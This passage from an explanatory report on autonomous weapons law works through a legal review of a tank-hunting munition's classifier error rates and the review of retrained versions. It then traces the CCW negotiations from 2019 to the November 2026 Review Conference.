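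The lawyer then asks what the classifier must recognise. The army had written "armoured vehicles", which would include armoured ambulances and the carriers of a peacekeeping force that patrols nearby. The lawyer has the category narrowed to tanks, and the engineer asks for test results from each setting. The munition flags 90 per cent of tanks in every setting. The table shows how it classified civilian vehicles, each filmed on a separate occasion.

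| Setting | Civilian vehicles shown | Wrongly flagged | Upper bound on the false positive rate | Most civilian vehicles per tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steppe, summer day | 3,000 | 2 | 0.21% | 23 |
| Steppe, summer night | 1,000 | 3 | 0.8% | 6 |
| Steppe, snow | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 5 |
| Farmland at harvest | 600 | 30 | 7% | Fewer than 1 |
| Towns | 0 | – | Unknown | None |

The last column depends on a standard that the reviewers chose, since the law sets none. They want at least 19 strikes in 20 to hit tanks, even if the false positive rate is as high as the upper bound. The number of civilian vehicles per tank can be at most the share of tanks flagged divided by 19 times that upper bound. In daylight on the steppe that is 0.9 / (19 × 0.0021), or about 23. The munition made no mistakes in snow, but its limit there is stricter than at night because the testers showed it fewer vehicles, which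 makes the upper bound higher.

The munition meets the standard on the steppe but fails it badly over farmland at harvest. Nobody has any data for towns. Article 36 requires the state to determine whether the use would be unlawful, and the reviewers cannot do that without evidence, so they refuse to approve the munition for towns. The army can fund the tests if it later wants to use the munition there.

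The engineer also looks for conditions in which the whole system fails, even if the classifier works. In three of 40 flights with satellite navigation jammed, the munition drifted out of its search area without detecting the drift. A combine harvester of a type missing from the training images scored 0.97 as a tank. A tank crew who climbed out with their hands up would not have been safe, because the profile covers the tank and the software ignores people. The munition hits about eight seconds after its final decision, which would also leave little time to surrender.

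The manufacturer changes the software so that the munition crashes in an empty spot when it loses its position, and adds a check that rejects unfamiliar objects. The engineer has both tested, since the check is another learned component with errors of its own. The reviewers then approve the munition with these limits:

- The army may use it only against tanks, only over open steppe, and with the tested software version and confidence threshold.
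- Each search area may cover no more than 20 square kilometres for 20 minutes, and the munition may not search on the way there.
- Reconnaissance must have seen enemy tanks in the area within the past 15 minutes, and civilian traffic must be below the figure in the table.
- Commanders must not launch it if crews in the area appear to be surrendering.
- The army must record every launch and every known mistake, and send the records to the reviewers every three months.

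The munition is therefore not indiscriminate by nature, even under the ICRC's strict 2025 wording, provided that commanders keep to the limits in practice.

### When retraining makes a new weapon

Six months later the enemy begins covering its tanks with nets, and the munition misses most of them. The manufacturer adds 5,000 pictures of netted tanks to the training data and retrains the network. The airframe, warhead and manual are unchanged, so to the soldiers it is the same weapon. But the network's internal numbers have changed throughout, and the new version may attack different things.

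Under the American directive, a modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential. The rule sensibly covers changes of place as well as changes of software. If an army moves an unaltered munition from steppe to jungle, the environment has changed and the earlier test results no longer apply.

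The word "substantially" is hard to apply. Retraining a weapon on netted tanks can change it substantially even though the target is still a tank, because netting hides much of what separates a tank from a haystack or a lorry under a tarpaulin. If the old version flagged 1 in 300 covered lorries and the new one flags 30 in 300, the average false positive rate over all civilian vehicles might hardly change, because few of them have covers. Reviewers should therefore compare how the two versions behave on each category of protected object, rather than judge the change by how much the programmers altered.

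Lowering the confidence threshold changes only one number and needs no retraining, but it leads to more attacks on civilian vehicles, so a reviewer should treat it as a change to the weapon too.

A full review of every version would protect civilians best, but armies at war may want new versions every few weeks. The directive requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, which helps them correct mistakes. It also requires tests to show that further changes have not degraded critical safety features. It leaves to judgement which changes need only tests and which need new approval.

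Reviewers could settle this in advance by approving a procedure for updates along with the weapon. A new version might enter service without another legal review if, on images the developers have never seen, it makes no more errors than the old one in any category on a fixed list. Any change to the targets, places or threshold would still need legal review. For the netted tanks, someone would have to think of putting covered lorries on the list. The procedure also can't cover a munition that keeps learning in flight.

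### Whether reviews are enough

The United States and several other military powers argue that existing law, applied through national reviews, can deal with autonomous weapons without a new treaty. One advantage of reviews is that each covers a particular weapon in particular places, so a state can allow a tank-hunting weapon on the steppe and refuse it in towns, whereas a ban on learned targeting would rule out both uses. Reviewers can also see classified test data that no state would hand to foreign inspectors. The duty to review new weapons already binds more than 170 states, while negotiating a new treaty could take many years.

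The strongest objection is that most of those states do not appear to carry out the required reviews, and those that do keep the results secret. An outsider cannot tell whether a review required 3,000 trials or 30, or whether the trials included tractors. Reviewers also work for the government that wants the weapon, and the pressure on them grows in wartime, when an American official can ask for a waiver and other armies might skip the review without telling anyone.

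States also lack a common standard. The reviewers in the example insisted on 19 correct strikes in 20. A state that followed Norway's "more likely than not" test could approve the same munition for use in much heavier civilian traffic. At a false positive rate of 7 per cent, slightly more than half the strikes would still be correct with about 12 civilian vehicles per tank, so that state might allow the munition over the farmland at harvest.

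These are reasons to improve reviews and agree on stricter rules, but not to replace reviews with a treaty. No inspector can see from the outside whether a classifier confuses tractors with tanks, so a treaty that banned unpredictable targeting software would also depend on national testing. The ICRC recommends reviews and also proposes a new treaty. The two complement each other, since a treaty could set the standard of accuracy that each reviewer now has to invent.

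States could make reviews more credible without revealing how to defeat their weapons. They could publish the kinds of civilian object used in their tests, the number of independent trials and the rules for approving a retrained version, while keeping the images and results secret. They could also report how many weapons their lawyers have restricted or rejected.

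## What governments have agreed about autonomous weapons

A treaty could set the standard of accuracy that weapons reviewers now choose for themselves. Governments have discussed one mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty whose protocols include the one on mines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. After more than ten years of talks, the parties have agreed on general principles and a working description of autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they also agreed to draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

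### The guiding principles of 2019

The talks began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped draft, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Under the principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people cannot delegate their responsibility for obeying it to machines.

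The principles do not mention the ban on indiscriminate weapons, so a government could accept all eleven and still hold that the ban covers most weapons with learned classifiers, or none of them.

In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements could therefore become part of a treaty or a political declaration, or not be adopted at all. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had delegations work on a single draft, the "rolling text", which he kept revising.

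### The draft of December 2025

The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), was provisional, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. Two of its prohibitions are relevant to learned classifiers.

The first would have prohibited the use, in all circumstances, of lethal autonomous weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate". The draft did not define the term, so supporters of the ICRC's 2022 wording and of its stricter 2025 wording could both have agreed to the sentence, and the dispute over the term's meaning would have continued.

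The second would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires, "in the circumstances of their use". Those last words make this a rule about particular uses. It would stop an army from launching the tractor-attacking munition over farmland, but not over the desert. Clause (c) of Article 51(4) mentions only effects that cannot be limited. By adding "anticipated", the draft came close to the ICRC's argument about opaque classifiers. A commander who could not foresee what a classifier would attack in a certain village could not launch the weapon there, even if the classifier then made no mistakes.

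The draft also listed measures that states "should" take to keep weapons under human judgement and control. Three of them concern targeting:

- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- ensuring that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning"
- restricting the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects"

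The second measure is the draft's only mention of machine learning. "Mission parameters" most naturally means settings such as the search area, the time limit and the type of target. A munition that adjusted its own classifier in flight could keep its target type set to "tanks" while gradually changing which objects it recognised as tanks. A state could have argued that no parameter had changed, or that the change was not significant.

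The phrase "military objects" is also imprecise. Additional Protocol I uses "military objectives", which can include people. Read literally, the draft would have barred autonomous weapons from targeting soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC has cited the clause as limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, but a state could argue that a bus is a military object while it is carrying soldiers.

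The December draft did not mention predictability, reliability or explainability. In comments on the draft in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked the chair to restore text on these qualities, and he did so within a few months.

### What the group deleted

The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists a draft final report of 7 July 2026, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The group adopted the final report on the evening of 4 September.

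The July draft was stronger than the December one on predictability. According to the ICRC, it required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. It also required explainability and traceability (being able to reconstruct afterwards how the weapon came to attack). It kept the ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited, but the limit on types of target had already been removed.

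Most of the other cuts came in the last week. In den Bosch explained on 3 September that he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transfer, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In the December version, it said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. The paragraph mattered for weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, because a ban on use alone would let an army stockpile them.

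The revised draft still contained terms that some delegations did not regard as agreed language in humanitarian law. In den Bosch said he had kept them, with an added explanation, because many other delegations valued them. The disputed terms were probably those on predictability and reliability, since Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability the same day. The following afternoon he "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that lets talks run past a deadline, and asked delegations to return at 7.30 p.m.

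The next week, delegations described the result at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, the convention's periodic gathering of all parties. According to another automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of fundamental changes that a few delegations brought forward at the last minute. Austria did not list the deleted paragraphs there, but it had already named the one on manufacture, and other delegations named the rest.

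| Provision | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, according to delegations |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Included | Missing (Brazil, ICRC) |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned, but required in the July 2026 draft | Missing (Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Norway) |
| Human approval before a weapon changes its mission parameters | Recommended for significant changes | Missing (France, Norway) |
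| Legal review of modified weapons | Recommended | Missing (France, Ireland, United States) |
| Ban on making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Included | Missing since 3 September (Austria, Belgium, Brazil) |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Missing (Cuba, Ireland, Panama) |

Brazil said that every earlier version had referred to predictability and reliability, but the December draft did not. The mission-parameters clause seems to have been deleted in the last hours of the negotiations, since Türkiye was still recording how it interpreted a paragraph on the subject on the afternoon of 4 September. The hardest bargaining took place in informal evening sessions, so the public record does not show who demanded each deletion.

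Under the December draft, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. This would have covered the classifier that engineers retrained on tanks hidden under nets. With that clause dropped, a new review depends on each state's own rules and, if the state is a party to Additional Protocol I, on how it interprets Article 36.

### What the adopted report contains

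In den Bosch, presenting the report, said that it characterised lethal autonomous weapons, affirmed that humanitarian law and its prohibitions apply to them, required control and human judgement, and included measures on risk and accountability. France praised the report's "clear prohibitions" and its distinction between systems to prohibit and systems to regulate. Brazil thought the group had diluted the prohibitions.

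The group took years to agree on the characterisation. One dispute was over the word "identify", which the group dropped from the definition for a time, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*. A few hours before the adoption, In den Bosch put two points on record, according to a United Nations transcript. First, the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose. Second, it covers a weapon that itself decides which objects to attack within a "category or class of targets", as distinct from one sent against a "specific group of targets" that people have identified, such as a particular formation.

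This is close to the distinction that the American directive draws between a particular formation of tanks and a model of tank. The distinction does not depend on whether the classifier is learned or how accurate it is.

Falling under the report's characterisation does not make a weapon unlawful. The report treats weapons that choose targets within a class as something to regulate, which fits the broad reading of "specific military objective". If most states had thought that no such weapon could be directed at a specific objective, they would have had good reason to demand a ban on all of them. But the report is only modest evidence for the broad reading, because states joined the consensus for different reasons and the characterisation may change.

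### Whether existing law is enough

Russia's delegation told the September meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control over them.

The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report*, Vol. 14, No. 2). By September it had accepted a text that refers to both control and human judgement, and called the paragraphs on them a critical advance. But it said the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when states should review modified ones. It suggested a mandate of several years, with subgroups for legal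 and technical questions.

India wanted further discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Israel stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of any agreement.

Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African parties, called for negotiations. Austria argued that without common rules, a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law. Mexico thought the deletions had at least shown which subjects needed rules. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with non-binding parts. According to Varella, the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft grew from just over 40 to more than 70 during one week in March. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties among them.

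Singapore shares the hope for binding rules but has a practical objection to moving quickly. It doubts that a treaty would be effective if the states that develop and use these weapons stayed out. This is a serious difficulty for a treaty, but it does not support the claim that existing law is clear. States that accept every rule of humanitarian law still disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack, and about whether a single expected unlawful use makes a weapon indiscriminate by nature. The United States has asked for more time to work out how the rules apply, which suggests that it also considers some questions unsettled.

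### The Red Cross proposals

In August 2026 the ICRC asked the group to add two rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, the wording the Ottawa Convention uses to define anti-personnel mines. It would also prohibit those that use any other target profile representing a person. The second would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature.

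The ICRC gave three reasons for recommending a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It found it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. Police forces might use the weapons, although human rights law permits lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

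The ICRC acknowledges that the proposals go further than the existing ban, describing its new prohibitions and restrictions as "additional and complementary" to existing law. A munition that recognises soldiers need not be indiscriminate by nature if an army can confine it to a trench line without civilians, but the proposed rule would prohibit it anyway, partly to protect soldiers trying to surrender.

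The rule on targets would also exclude some weapons that pose little danger to civilians. It would forbid an attack on the pick-up truck with the rocket launcher even if the weapon's sensor detected the firing, because the truck is a military objective only by use. The rule's advantage is that a reviewer can check a list of target types much more easily than a claim that a sensor detects military use.

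The report includes neither the proposed ban on anti-personnel systems nor the proposed ban on unpredictable ones. The ICRC told the September meeting that states still had to settle both issues in treaty negotiations. It also said the report restated general rules of humanitarian law without turning them into operational guidance for the people who develop and use the weapons, which it called "a missed opportunity".

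### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Panama, New Zealand, Mexico, Brazil, Ireland, Belgium and Austria campaigned hardest for a binding protocol. They wanted states to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The legal news service Jurist describes those 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment.

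The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties gave the Group of Governmental Experts two years, 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide only after the drafting is finished.

The *Guardian* attributed the failure to Russian objections, while Jurist and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) name both Russia and the United States. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law covers autonomous weapons, while the United States argued for voluntary norms.

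The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) was less positive, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed to a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now draft an instrument, not just elements of one. But it is closer to the American request for several more years of expert work than to the one-year negotiation the seven states wanted. The consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so Russia or the United States could withhold agreement unless the text is non-binding.

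The convention can produce binding rules when the main military powers agree, as it did in 2003 with a protocol on explosive remnants of war. Norway cited the mandate for the talks on that protocol as a model for involving technical experts. If the powers do not agree, the other states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. South Africa warned in September that separate talks would divide states further.

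### What the agreement adds to the ban

The 2026 report creates no new obligation. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text only reflects duties each state already has, and that accepting the text does not mean accepting it as settled customary law. If other states take the same view, the report is weak evidence of custom even where its wording is firm. Panama made the opposite reservation, that nobody may interpret the report as weakening existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

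One determined delegation can keep a sentence out of a consensus report, so the deletion of the text on predictability does not show that states rejected the ICRC's argument about opaque classifiers, although opponents of a wide ban might argue that it does. The ICRC says that the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support. Still, the deletion makes it harder to claim that existing law already requires predictability in a form that states accept. The ICRC had presented the July wording as putting the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice, and at least one government was unwilling to endorse it as such.

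The report says little specifically about target recognition by machine learning. Norway welcomed its acknowledgement of the need to reduce bias, which in the December draft included bias in data sets. An army that followed this advice might notice that its training images contained hundreds of tanks but no tractors. No delegation mentioned an error rate, a minimum number of trials or a rule that treats learned target profiles differently from written ones. The clause on real-time machine learning, which would have distinguished a fixed classifier from one that changes itself in flight, was dropped.

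The provision most relevant to opaque classifiers is a requirement that people can understand how a weapon is used and what effects it is likely to have in different circumstances. In den Bosch said on 3 September that he had changed the wording because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. States must therefore ensure only that the effects "can be understood". A frozen classifier that an army has tested thoroughly over the steppe would probably meet this requirement there, even if nobody could explain how it recognises a tank. A munition that goes on learning in flight would be much less likely to meet it, because its classifier would have changed since the army tested it.
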